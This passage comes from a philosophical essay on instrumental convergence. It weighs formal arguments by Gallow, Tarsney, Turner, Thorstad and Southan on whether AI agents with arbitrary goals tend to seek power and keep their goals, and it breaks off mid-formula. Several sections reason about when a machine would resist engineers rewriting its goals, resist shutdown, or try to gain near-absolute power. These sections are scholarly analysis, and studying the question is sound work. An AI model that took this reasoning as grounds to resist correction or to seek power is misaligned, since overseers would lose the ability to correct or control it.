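The minimum is 25 per cent for three acts, 12.5 per cent for four and 1 in 512 for ten. An act comes close to the minimum if it leaves so much to chance that its expected utility is almost certain to be near μ. It is then best only if all its rivals have expected utilities below μ, and each has an even chance of that.

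These results are not enough to establish Bostrom's thesis. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance. Sia may leave more to chance by improving her own mind, since she can't easily foresee what she would choose once she was cleverer. Even a favoured act can be very improbable. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

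### Choices that lead to further choices

Resources are useful mainly for what an agent can do with them later, so we also need to look at decisions made in stages. In Gallow's Take or Wait, Sia is offered a different prize each day. She can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one.

Suppose there are five prizes, *a* to *e*, whose values to the agent are independent draws from the same distribution. She knows what the prizes are and how much she wants each one. She should take *a* on the first day only if it is the best of the five. The probability of that is 1/5, so the probability that waiting is best is 4/5. With a hundred prizes, the probability that waiting is best is 99/100.

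The result is the same whether Sia is a sophisticated or a resolute chooser. If she is sophisticated, she compares *a* with the best of the prizes she could take later; if she is resolute, she compares five plans, four of which begin with waiting. Gallow concludes that, other things being equal, Sia will favour choices that allow her more choices later.

Other things may not be equal. Suppose each prize is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, going home with nothing is worth 0, and there is a chance *r* that the organisers cancel the game after the first day. The probability that waiting is best is then

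(4/5) × (1 − *r*).

This falls to one half when *r* is 3/8. But this result assumes that Sia dislikes going home with nothing, which we aren't supposed to know.

Gallow shows that an option can allow for more choices later while making an agent less likely to stay alive. In each round of a game, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, so playing allows for more choices but doesn't guarantee them. Suppose there are at most four rounds. She then has five plans, which are to take the safe option in the first, second, third or fourth round, or never to take it. If she is equally likely to choose any of these plans, as Gallow supposes, the probability that she begins by pulling the trigger is four in five.

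The result also depends on what Sia can care about. Suppose she cares only about whether she ends up alive or dead, and each is equally likely to be what she wants. The safe option in the first round is then best half the time. It is best four times in five only if she can also care, independently, about which plan she follows. Similarly, if prizes *b* to *e* are the same mug in four colours and she doesn't care about colour, waiting is better than taking *a* only half the time. We can learn little from counting later choices until we know which of them differ in ways that matter to her.

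### When more options can't hurt

In some decisions we can make a prediction without counting anything. Tarsney considers agents whose utilities attach only to final outcomes. A *lottery* is an assignment of probabilities to those outcomes, and each position an agent could be in makes a certain set of lotteries available to her. Let L₁ and L₂ be the sets available in two positions, and suppose that L₂ contains everything in L₁. For any utility function *u*,

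max of EU over L₂ ≥ max of EU over L₁,

because whatever is best in the smaller set is also in the larger one. No such agent could do worse, by her own standards, by moving to the larger set, whatever she wants.

Suppose an agent is choosing between a café that serves only soup and one that serves soup and salad, and she cares only about what she eats. Under half of all random utility functions, she prefers salad and so prefers the second café. Under the other half, she prefers soup and is indifferent between the cafés, so she never prefers the first.

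The guarantee disappears once her goals can concern how she gets her lunch. She might then value three outcomes differently: soup at the first café, soup at the second and salad at the second. If their values are independent draws from the same distribution, a third of random agents will prefer the first café, despite its shorter menu, and two thirds will prefer the second.

It can also be rational to want fewer options. Gallow points out that choosing from a longer menu takes more effort, and that other people may resent someone who has more options than they do. Tarsney allows that an agent could dislike power-seeking in itself, so strongly that no gain would outweigh the dislike. He still expects a tendency towards power, because if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no reason to think it more likely to dislike power-seeking than to like it. The café example supports his view,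 since the longer menu is still the better choice two times in three.

### Theorems about reward and power

The best-known results of this kind come from research on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove that most goals favour keeping options open. They use a Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states in which each act takes the agent from one state to another, possibly with an element of chance. Each state has a reward. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the greatest discounted total reward.

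They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. If *V*\*(*s*) is the most an agent can earn starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* at the start, then

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of *V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*),

where the average is taken over some distribution of reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out a reward that the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

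In their example, an agent can go left into one room, go right into another, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either. The left-hand room is similar, except that the agent can stay in only one of its states. If every reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, since the agent gets whatever reward that state has. A state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the better of two such rewards. For a very patient agent, the matching state on the left has a power of about 0.58.

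A distribution concentrated on goals that reward only shutdown would instead give the shutdown state the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore need a claim about most goals that doesn't depend on choosing one distribution. They get it by taking any distribution and swapping the rewards among the states. In Thorstad's somewhat simplified restatement of their main results, one set of options *contains a copy* of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns everything the agent could do with the second set into something it could do with the first.

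1. If the options from state *s* contain a copy of the options from state *t*, then *s* has more power than *t* on at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the reverse.
2. If two acts lead to regions that the agent can't otherwise reach, and the options in one region contain a copy of those in the other, then at least as many rearrangements make the larger region the more likely to be optimal as make the smaller one so.

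Both results hold for every discount rate. In the example, most rearrangements favour going right over going left, and going left over shutting down.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a simpler illustration. Pac-Man can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple. The ghost gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so twice as many assignments favour staying alive.

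They also show that Pac-Man needn't choose optimally. Suppose a dial with six settings controls him, and he goes to the ghost only when it is set to 1. Five of the six settings then keep him alive, though he isn't maximising anything. The result depends on being able to match each setting that sends him to the ghost with others that send him to the fruit. Turner and Tadepalli call such decision-makers *retargetable*. If each ghost setting can be matched with *n* fruit settings, and no two ghost settings share a match, then there are at least *n* times as many fruit settings as ghost settings. A Pac-Man who went to the ghost at every setting wouldn't be retargetable, so the result wouldn't apply to him.

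This extension answers the objection that real machines don't choose optimally. But the result is still about the proportion of settings, so it predicts what a machine will do only if we have some reason to think its setting is typical.

### What rearranging the rewards leaves out

Thorstad makes this complaint about the original theorem. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and nothing else at more than 2. She would go right if we swapped the values of shutdown and a state in the right-hand room, but she acts on the values she has. Thorstad himself values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of rearrangements of his values that favour a crime, without making him any more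 dangerous.

A defender could reply that we know how Thorstad turned out, but not how a future machine will. Counting rearrangements is more reasonable when we know nothing else, but we will know something about a machine that people have designed and trained. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that such theorems make few assumptions about the designers, so they show at most that designers will have to use some judgement. The theorem doesn't help us tell whether that judgement will be good enough.

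His Dreamland example, which concerns the counting itself, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room, so most rearrangements of the rewards favour entering it. If the theorem predicts behaviour, we could make dangerous machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. But a sensible machine might treat all that sheep-counting as much the same as being shut down, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do.

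The second alternative is more plausible. An agent who wants paperclips will find none in Dreamland, however many rooms it has. This is the same problem as the mug in four colours. A position gives an agent more of what she wants only if its extra options differ in ways she cares about, and we can't tell by counting states whether they do.

Thorstad also argues that the theorem concerns the wrong conclusion. Turner and colleagues count an agent as seeking power if it puts itself in a better position to achieve a range of goals, which someone who wants to save the whales would also do. They conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they prove. An agent could avoid being shut down without taking anything people need.

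An earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals with resources directly. Their model, which Thorstad sets out, divides the universe into regions, and an agent adds up the value it gives to the state of each one. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will take the region's resources whenever this lets it gain more elsewhere. If it does care, but the region's best and worst states differ in value by at most *c*, it will still take the resources if it can gain more than *c* by using them elsewhere.

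This is hard to deny, but Thorstad doesn't find it surprising. He points out that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. The danger to people depends on how much the agent values the region they live in. If its designers made that value high, the same theorem implies that the agent would take resources from other regions and bring them to that one.

### Tarsney's three grades of convergence

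Tarsney tries to keep what is right in these theorems while assuming less about the agent's surroundings. His agents move through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes. He assumes the number of outcomes is finite and at least three.

Tarsney also assumes less about random goals than Gallow does. He counts a utility function as randomly generated if it comes from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, doesn't rule out any range of utility functions, and gives zero probability to being indifferent between all outcomes. The utilities of different outcomes needn't be independent or follow a bell curve. He accepts a claim of convergence only if it holds for every such distribution.

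He then distinguishes three grades of convergence. Suppose a random agent must choose between two positions, and one ranks above the other in some respect, such as power. That respect is

- *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one;
- *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher position;
- *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses the higher position with probability 1.

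Power, for Tarsney, is the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, and he considers four ways of making "wider" precise.

| Definition | One position gives more power than another if | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the other offers, and some more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers lies inside its range, not on the edge | Absolute |
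| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

The second café is an example of inclusion. In an example of interiority, a woman faces three outcomes, each with a probability of one third, and then acquires a device that can move five percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Unless she is indifferent between all three, she can use it to move probability from an outcome she likes less to one she likes more. This improves her prospects whatever she wants, so every agent of this kind will prefer to have the device.

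Permuted inclusion is weaker because extra options can be useless. Suppose one position gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A second position offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels A and B in the first position, its lottery matches the first of these two, so the second position offers that lottery and an additional one. But an agent who prefers A to B will choose the first position, an agent who prefers B to A will choose the second, and the two preferences are equally likely. The additional lottery appeals only to agents who prefer B to A, and they would have chosen the second position without it.

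Tarsney thinks these definitions cover several of the things on Bostrom's list. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one available lottery. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, staying alive gives it at least as many options. Free information never removes an option either, since the agent can ignore it, as in Good's theorem. Money, energy and computing power may widen an agent's range in every direction, as the device does, though Tarsney admits that this requires more idealisation.

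Gallow would say that this makes the result too easy, because gaining abilities without giving anything up can't make an agent worse off. Tarsney replies that agents will also accept some risk to get more power. The woman, for example, would still acquire the device if doing so carried a small enough risk of something she would hate. But he agrees that inclusion and interiority will rarely apply to real choices, since nearly every act rules out something that another act would leave open.

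### Why power can't rank everything

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions, including a ranking by overall power, can be convergent, even in a modest sense. Under his assumptions, when each of two positions allows something that the other rules out, we can't always say which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

His proof compares two kinds of control over *n* outcomes. With ten outcomes, an agent in the *veto* position can rule out one, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. An agent in the *boost* position can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent who is easy to please values nine of the outcomes at 1 and one at 0, while an agent who is hard to please values one at 1 and nine at 0.

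| Agent | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one outcome she would mind, and the hard-to-please agent wants the best chance of the one outcome she would like. Tarsney's assumptions allow populations in which almost every agent is easy to please and others in which almost every agent is hard to please. A ranking that puts either the veto or the boost above the other will therefore be wrong about most agents in one of these populations. A ranking that treats them as equal will be wrong about most agents in both.

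A designer who knew which sort of agent she was building could make a prediction, but only by using information about its goals.

### Agents who could control almost everything

The difficulty disappears when an agent has absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent can have its favourite outcome, so no expected utility maximiser of the kind he describes would prefer any other position. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small change in expected utility.

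That doesn't mean every agent would try to get it. Let an agent's best outcome be worth 1 and its worst 0, and let *v* be the expected utility of its best alternative to seeking absolute power. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise leads to the worst outcome, the agent should make the attempt if and only if

*p* > *v*.

An easy-to-please agent that can already expect a utility of 0.95 should seek near-absolute power only if it is more than 95 per cent sure of success. A hard-to-please agent that can expect only 0.05 should try even with a one-in-ten chance. Tarsney therefore says that most agents will be tempted to seek such power unless they already have very good prospects or would lose a great deal by seeking it.

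How much this tells us about real machines depends on the world they will operate in. If one machine could come to control almost everything, convergence would be a fairly good guide to what it would pursue. If machines are instead surrounded by rivals, as powerful people are now, absolute power will be out of reach, and attempts to get more power will be risky and may rule out other things an agent could want, such as a quiet life. Tarsney thinks convergence may then predict relatively little.

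### Whether the distribution is arbitrary

All these results depend on spreading probabilities or counts over goals, and someone might object that there is no correct way to do this. The objection has some force against Gallow, because his third proposition assumes that a world is as likely to be well above the average as well below it, and ignorance doesn't require that. Suppose Sia is hard to please: each world independently has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 1 to her and is otherwise worth 0. She can have one world for certain or a gamble with an even chance of each of two others. The gamble is better with a probability of about 17 per cent, the certain world is better with a probability of about 10 per cent, and otherwise they are equal. If each world has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 1, the figures are reversed. So two acts needn't be equally likely to be preferred, even if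 we have no idea which worlds she likes.

Tarsney largely avoids this problem, because he counts something as convergent only if it is favoured on every distribution that meets his conditions. He gives up completeness to do so, as the veto and the boost show. He still treats all outcomes alike, so we have to say what counts as one outcome. If "Sia survives" and "Sia dies" are one outcome each, a random utility function will favour survival only half the time, but if we divide "Sia survives" into ninety-nine outcomes, it will nearly always give some form of survival the highest value. Tarsney's first two definitions involve no relabelling, so the larger set keeps its advantage when we divide outcomes more finely, provided the agent's goals still concern only how things turn out.

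None of these writers needs to believe that real machines will have random goals. Gallow grants the assumption for the sake of argument and suggests that a system trained for a task may well come to want to do that task. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that the goals of real machines will be close to random. A random distribution represents what we could predict if we knew nothing about an agent's goals, and any evidence about how it was trained should change the prediction.

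### Whether the models leave out the important acts

Another possible objection is that Gallow finds so little convergence because his examples contain nothing worth seizing. In Take or Wait, Sia can't buy anything, build anything or take control of the game. His third proposition does cover a one-off choice between seizing a power station and leaving it alone, but it treats having the power station as a final outcome that Sia may or may not like, whereas Bostrom's point was that she could use it for something else.

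We can add resources to Gallow's example and keep his method. Suppose Sia can take prize *a* today or spend the day earning a coin that will buy her any one of *b*, *c*, *d* or *e* tomorrow. This decision has the same structure as the earlier one about waiting, so earning the coin is best in four cases out of five. By Gallow's own reasoning, randomly sampled desires favour acquiring resources in any decision where the resources give her a wider choice of prizes, as the coin does.

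Gallow could accept this and reply that we built the advantage into the decision. Whether real resources work like the coin depends on what an agent must do to get them and what choices it has afterwards. He doubts, for example, that exterminating humans would leave Sia with more choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on her and she might face fewer without them. That doubt seems fair for extermination, but less so for money or electricity, which ordinarily do give an agent more choices.

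Gallow's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. He says that for most items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which a random agent is no more likely to pursue the item than not. Bostrom could agree, because he claimed only that these things are useful in a wide range of situations and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them, which allows for exceptions. Whether agents are likely to pursue them depends on how common the exceptions are, and Gallow's method can't determine that because it has no distribution over decisions.

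Finally, an act can be dangerous without being convergent. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow's third proposition gives that chance when seizing power is one of two options. If it is one of four, his fifth proposition still puts the chance at 12.5 per cent or more. In these cases the danger would come from knowing nothing about the machine's goals, rather than from any tendency of different goals to favour the same means.

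## Whether every agent has reason to keep its goals

In models with random goals, an agent's goals usually don't change during a decision. But people's goals change, and engineers may be able to rewrite a machine's. Bostrom's list includes keeping one's present goals. Gallow doubts most of the list but thinks this item is the most plausible.

The standard argument appears in a sentence of the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018): an agent makes its end more likely to be achieved by ensuring that future versions of itself pursue the same goals. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

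1. An agent's later efforts would make its present goal more likely to be achieved.
2. It will make those efforts only if it still has the goal.
3. So losing the goal would make the goal less likely to be achieved.
4. So the agent has an instrumental reason to keep the goal, whatever it is.

In a popular illustration, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he now wants nobody killed and can foresee what he would do after taking it.

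Promotionalists can easily accept this argument. Suppose Marian wants a certain wall to be blue. Painting it will take her two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. If the wall has a 90 per cent chance of ending up blue if she presses and a 5 per cent chance if she doesn't, pressing promotes her goal. So she has a reason to press, though she may have a better reason not to.

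### The timing problem

Marian's story is a simplified version of one told by Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, who deny that instrumental rationality requires her to press the button. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it. Their claim is that an agent who drops a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to a goal she has. Applied to Marian, the argument is roughly this:

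1. An agent is instrumentally irrational only if she fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.
2. On the first day, Marian has her goal and paints.
3. On the second day, she doesn't paint, but she no longer has the goal.
4. So there is no time at which she is instrumentally irrational.

In another example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, so when she turns down a friend's cake on Tuesday, she isn't frustrating anything she still wants.

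Marian may still seem foolish to give up a good project for no reason. Southan and colleagues would call this a matter of ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons, as distinct from means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to whatever ends one has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows he will do so if and only if he intends to press a certain button. If he intends to press it, his means suit his end. Someone who thinks he should want something else is criticising his ends-rationality.

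Bostrom can't use ends-rationality to defend the standard argument, since the argument is supposed to cover machines that never ask whether their goals are worth having. A machine that did ask might find a reason to change them. Gandhi's refusal is also less helpful than it seems, because he presumably believes that killing is wrong, while a machine that wants to knock down buildings need not believe that leaving them standing is wrong. Southan imagines an altruist called Ally and an egoist called Egon, and says he would want an explanation if someone told him that both should protect their goals. Wanting something for its own sake doesn't obviously give a person a reason to go on wanting it.

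### The moment of deciding

Several readers objected online that the timing argument misses a mistake Marian makes on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue then, and she knows that it almost certainly won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Keeping the goal is therefore a means she needs, and she fails to take it while she still has the goal. If this is right, the argument's second step leaves out that mistake.

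Southan and colleagues anticipate this and call it the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure today that one will lack some necessary means tomorrow, as Marian would if she threw away her only paintbrush. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent then never fails at a goal while she has it.

This reason for the exception proves too much. Suppose a woman wants her garden to become a public park after her death. She must sign a will tonight, and she knows she will die before morning. If she doesn't bother to sign, the garden will go to a developer, but by then she will have no goals. She would never fail at a goal she still has, yet she would be as clearly instrumentally irrational as Marian would be without her brush. Her mistake would be neglecting the means while she has the end, whenever the failure comes.

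One could reply that keeping a goal is a special means, unlike signing a will, which is an ordinary one. But this reply would need a different explanation of what makes keeping a goal special. The best available explanation is that dropping a goal may itself be a way of being coherent.

### Wide and narrow scope

Philosophers read the requirement of means-end coherence in two ways, depending on how much of the sentence stating it the word "requires" governs. Let E be an end and M a means to it.

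- *Wide scope:* Rationality requires that, if you intend E and believe that you will achieve E only if you intend M, you intend M.
- *Narrow scope:* If you intend E and believe that you will achieve E only if you intend M, rationality requires that you intend M.

On the wide reading, which John Broome defends, rationality rules out a combination of attitudes, and you can comply by changing any of them. In Broome's example, a man on the windowsill of a burning hotel intends to live and believes he must go through the window to do so. The wide reading implies that he could become coherent by ceasing to intend to live. On the narrow reading, his intention and belief leave him only one way to comply, which is to intend to go through the window. If he stops intending to live, the requirement no longer applies to him, but he hasn't done what it required.

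For Marian, M is pressing the button. On the wide reading, she can either press it or stop intending the wall to be blue. If she drops the goal at the moment she gives up on pressing, she is never incoherent. On the narrow reading, she is required to intend to press as long as she has the goal and knows that achieving it requires pressing the button. If she decides to drop the goal instead, she violates that requirement.

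The wide reading therefore supports much of what Southan and colleagues claim, but it doesn't excuse Marian as they describe her. She keeps her goal through the first day and lets it lapse overnight. Early in the day she can put off the decision, since she could still press the button later. But at the last moment when pressing would work, she must either intend to press or drop the goal. If she does neither, and goes to bed still intending the wall to be blue, she is incoherent on both readings.

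Niko Kolodny has argued that many requirements of rationality are narrow, because some ways of making one's attitudes fit together don't look like reasoning. Someone who believes she ought to see a doctor, but doesn't intend to, would be rationalising if she dropped the belief merely because she lacks the intention. Dropping an end can look just as bad, as when a man decides he never wanted to learn German because he hasn't signed up for the class. But people often give up ends sensibly when they discover how demanding the means are, so the wide reading is easier to accept for ends than for beliefs.

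The wide reading has a further difficulty with ends that an agent can't give up. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, someone intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. The wide reading is attractive because it doesn't require him to intend the murder, since he can give up his intention to stay in power instead. But if he can't change either that intention or his belief, he can comply only by intending to kill his rival.

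A machine could be in the same position. Suppose it can't drop its goal by deciding to, and engineers will rewrite the goal tonight unless it stops them. If it believes that the goal will be achieved only if it intends to stop them, and it can't give up this belief, it can be coherent only by intending to stop them. We may deny that it *ought* to do so, just as we may deny that the politician ought to become a murderer. But the wide reading gives us no more reason than the narrow one to expect that a coherent machine in this position will let the engineers rewrite its goal. The wide reading allows agents to stay coherent by giving up a goal, but only agents that can give up goals at will have that option.

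### What the present goals recommend

Under expected utility theory, an agent evaluates every act, including one that would change its utilities, by the utilities it has when it chooses. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives an argument that this makes utility functions final. If an agent aims only to maximise its utility function and can foresee that an act would alter that function, it will never choose the act, because it would then stop maximising the utility it now cares about.

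Some of the online critics used this idea to argue that the timing problem arises only for very short-sighted agents. Suppose a machine will make ten paperclips today whatever happens. It can stay as it is and make ten a day for the next nine days, or let itself be turned into a baker that makes fifty cakes a day and no paperclips. Which option is better depends on what the machine wants today.

| What the machine wants today | Value of staying as it is | Value of becoming a baker |
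|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible over the ten days | 100 | 10 |
| As many paperclips as possible today | 10 | 10 |
| As much as possible, each day, of whatever it wants that day | 100 | 460 |

The last row counts a cake and a paperclip equally, which is a large assumption about how to compare the satisfaction of different goals. The machine that wants paperclips today is indifferent to becoming a baker, as the critics say. The one that wants paperclips over the ten days should refuse, and the one that wants its daily wants met should accept. It would be odd to build an agent of this last kind, since it would always have reason to give itself very easy goals.

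Southan and colleagues' side of the discussion replied that the timing problem shows only that an agent who drops a goal violates no requirement of instrumental rationality. On this reply, the problem isn't about any particular utility function and doesn't predict what agents will do. But for a machine that wants paperclips over the ten days, becoming a baker has the lower expected utility. If expected utility theory is the right account of instrumental rationality, choosing to become a baker violates one of its requirements. To maintain their conclusion for such a machine, Southan and colleagues would have to reject that account as well as the narrow reading of means-end coherence.

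### Keeping random desires

Gallow asks what Sia, an agent with random desires, would do if she could either keep her desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change them, in which case she would choose *a*.

If she cares only about which prize she gets, her choice is like the one between the two cafés with different menus. Half of random desires favour *b*, and these make it better for her to keep her desires. The other half leave her indifferent between keeping and changing them, so changing is never better.

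If she can also care about whether her desires change, three outcomes matter: getting *a* with her old desires, getting *b* with her old desires, and getting *a* with her new desires. If the values of these outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping her desires has a two-thirds chance of being best, because she keeps them in two of the three outcomes. Gallow claims only that the chance is more than one half, which follows from weaker assumptions.

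The exact figure depends on how much she cares about the change itself. If she cares mainly about the prize and only slightly about the change, keeping her desires is best about three times in four. When she wants *b*, she keeps her desires to get it, and when she wants *a*, her slight preference about the change decides and could go either way.

Gallow thinks the same mechanism will favour keeping one's desires in many other decisions. If Sia keeps her present desires, she can later choose whichever of two outcomes they favour, but if she changes them, only one outcome follows. This advantage can disappear when there are several ways to change. Suppose Sia can adopt any one of five new sets of desires, each leading to a different outcome, and all seven outcomes have independent values from the same distribution. Keeping her desires then has a two in seven chance of being best, which is higher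 than for any particular change, but the chance that *some* change is best is five in seven. To know whether a machine will keep its goals, and not just whether it will prefer keeping them to a given alternative, we need to know how many alternatives it has and whether it cares about the differences between them.

### When changing a goal serves it

Even an agent that cares about the future may do best by changing its goal. In Gallow's example, Sia repeatedly chooses which of two buttons to push. She currently wants only to push the left button as many times as possible. Pushing it makes her want only to push the right button as many times as possible, and pushing the right button makes her want only to push the left one.

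Suppose she has ten turns. Pushing the left button makes her want to push the right one, and pushing the right one restores her original desire. By alternating, she pushes the left button five times. If she refuses to touch either button, she keeps her goal but never achieves any of it. So changing her goal is the best way to achieve it, and the claim that a utility maximiser would *never* alter its utility function is false.

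The case is contrived, but Bostrom allows for more ordinary exceptions. An agent may miss out on profitable deals because nobody trusts it to do its part. If it could make itself value keeping promises for its own sake, and let others verify the change, it might achieve more of what it originally wanted. But the new goal could later conflict with its old ones, so it would have to judge whether the deals were worth that risk.

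### Goals about the world and goals about oneself

Much of the disagreement about Marian and Ronya comes from an ambiguity in what they want. The button has opposite effects on two goals Marian might have. She might want the wall to be blue by tomorrow night, which is a goal about the world. If the wall is still the wrong colour by then, that goal is unmet whether or not she still minds. Or she might want never to fail at anything she is trying to do at the time.

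| Marian's goal today | Chance of success if she presses | Chance of success if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| That the wall be blue by tomorrow night | .90 | .05 |
| That she not fail tomorrow at what she is then trying to do | .90 | 1 |

If she doesn't press, she won't be trying to paint the wall tomorrow, so she can't fail at it. (The figures are for an agent with no other projects.) An agent with the second goal has an instrumental reason to let her other goals lapse.

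One critic counted Ronya's failures in a similar way. If her goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it, she never fails if she keeps the goal and fails once if she abandons it. The reply was that she doesn't fail in either case, because refusing cake on Tuesday is a failure only by the standard of a goal she no longer has. Each count is correct for a different goal. In the critic's version, Ronya wants to eat cake whenever someone offers it. In the reply, she wants to eat it whenever someone offers it *and she still wants it*. Derek Parfit called desires of the second kind conditional on their own persistence. Many appetites are like this, so someone who enjoys a biscuit at four o'clock doesn't take precautions against losing her appetite at three.

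Some critics went further and denied that anything an agent would give up so easily could be a goal. A man who tells his boss that his goal is to finish a report, but has no desire to finish it, is hardly telling the truth. The critics' view is too strict, because an appetite for cake can move someone to cross town for one while it lasts. Southan prefers a broad definition that covers every kind of goal, and the critics give no good reason to exclude conditional ones. But the possibility of agents with conditional goals doesn't show that agents whose goals concern the world lack reason to keep them, and the goals in Bostrom's examples, such as making paperclips or calculating pi, are most naturally understood as goals about the world.

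Even then, an agent has reason to keep a goal only so far as its own later efforts would make a difference. Marian could hire a reliable painter this afternoon. If the wall would then have a 90 per cent chance of being blue whether or not she still cared about it, pressing the button wouldn't make a blue wall any more likely. Similarly, a machine with a thousand copies at work on the same project would lose little if engineers changed the goal of one of them. An agent who wanted to paint the wall *herself* couldn't hand the job to anyone else, so she would have a stronger reason to protect her goal.

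We can't infer from the orthogonality thesis which of these forms a machine's goals will take. A participant in the online discussion suggested that people will probably build machines that judge the future by their present goals, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful machines that aren't. Southan finds this plausible. He says his paper targets the argument from instrumental rationality alone, and that there could be other grounds for expecting a superintelligent machine to preserve its goals. But he points out that these other grounds require more assumptions about the machine than Bostrom or Omohundro might like, since both wanted to draw conclusions about machines that might be nothing like the ones we know.

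If a machine has reason to keep its goals, it may resist people who want to shut it down and change those goals. Gallow considers whether it would therefore try to get rid of all people, because they would remain a threat to its desires. He thinks this is far from clear, because people might also help it get what it wants, and other considerations could outweigh its interest in staying the same. If Marian were a machine, engineers who wanted to change her goal might get her to cooperate by offering to finish the wall.

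## Why the same kind of reason can favour cooperation or domination

The engineers who want to change Marian's goal need her cooperation only if she could get in their way. If she were much stronger than they are, she would have to consider whether she needed theirs. The same goals can give an agent instrumental reasons both to cooperate and to dominate. Which reasons are stronger may depend mostly on how much other people can help or harm the agent.

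### Hobbes on power and peace

Thomas Hobbes made both arguments in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 11, he attributes to everyone "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". People have different passions and different opinions about how to satisfy them, but they all want to be sure of satisfying their future desires. Hobbes says that even someone who would be content with moderate power may seek more, because he can't otherwise be sure of keeping what he has. People who compete for riches or office then have reason to kill, subdue or drive off their rivals.

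This is close to Bostrom's argument about resources. But in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. Nobody can make himself safe by strength alone, and everyone does badly in a war of all against all. So in chapter 14 he concludes that people should seek peace as long as they have any hope of getting it, and otherwise use every advantage of war.

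Hobbes's argument for peace relies on equality as well as on what people want. In chapter 31, he says that if any man had had irresistible power, he would have had no reason not to rule everyone else at his own discretion.

Even among equals, someone might make an agreement and break it when doing so benefits them. In chapter 15, Hobbes attributes this policy to "the Foole", who denies that justice exists. Hobbes answers that people survive by belonging to groups that protect them, and that a man who breaks agreements can stay in such a group only if the others misjudge him, which he can't count on. This is a good answer to someone who needs the group and might be found out, but it gives someone who doesn't need protection no reason to keep agreements.

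### Gauthier on the disposition to cooperate

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier answers the Fool by asking which disposition best serves an agent's goals. A *straightforward maximiser* breaks an agreement whenever that serves her goals better. A *constrained maximiser* keeps agreements with people she expects to do the same, even when she could gain by cheating them. She may do better overall, because people who can partly tell what others are like will offer her agreements that they wouldn't offer a straightforward maximiser.

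Say that two people get 2/3 each if they cooperate and 1/3 each if they don't, and that someone who cheats a cooperator gets 1 and leaves her with 0. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *m* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *e* the chance that a cheat fools one of them. The expected results are

- for a constrained maximiser, 1/3 + *rm*/3 − (1 − *r*)*e*/3;
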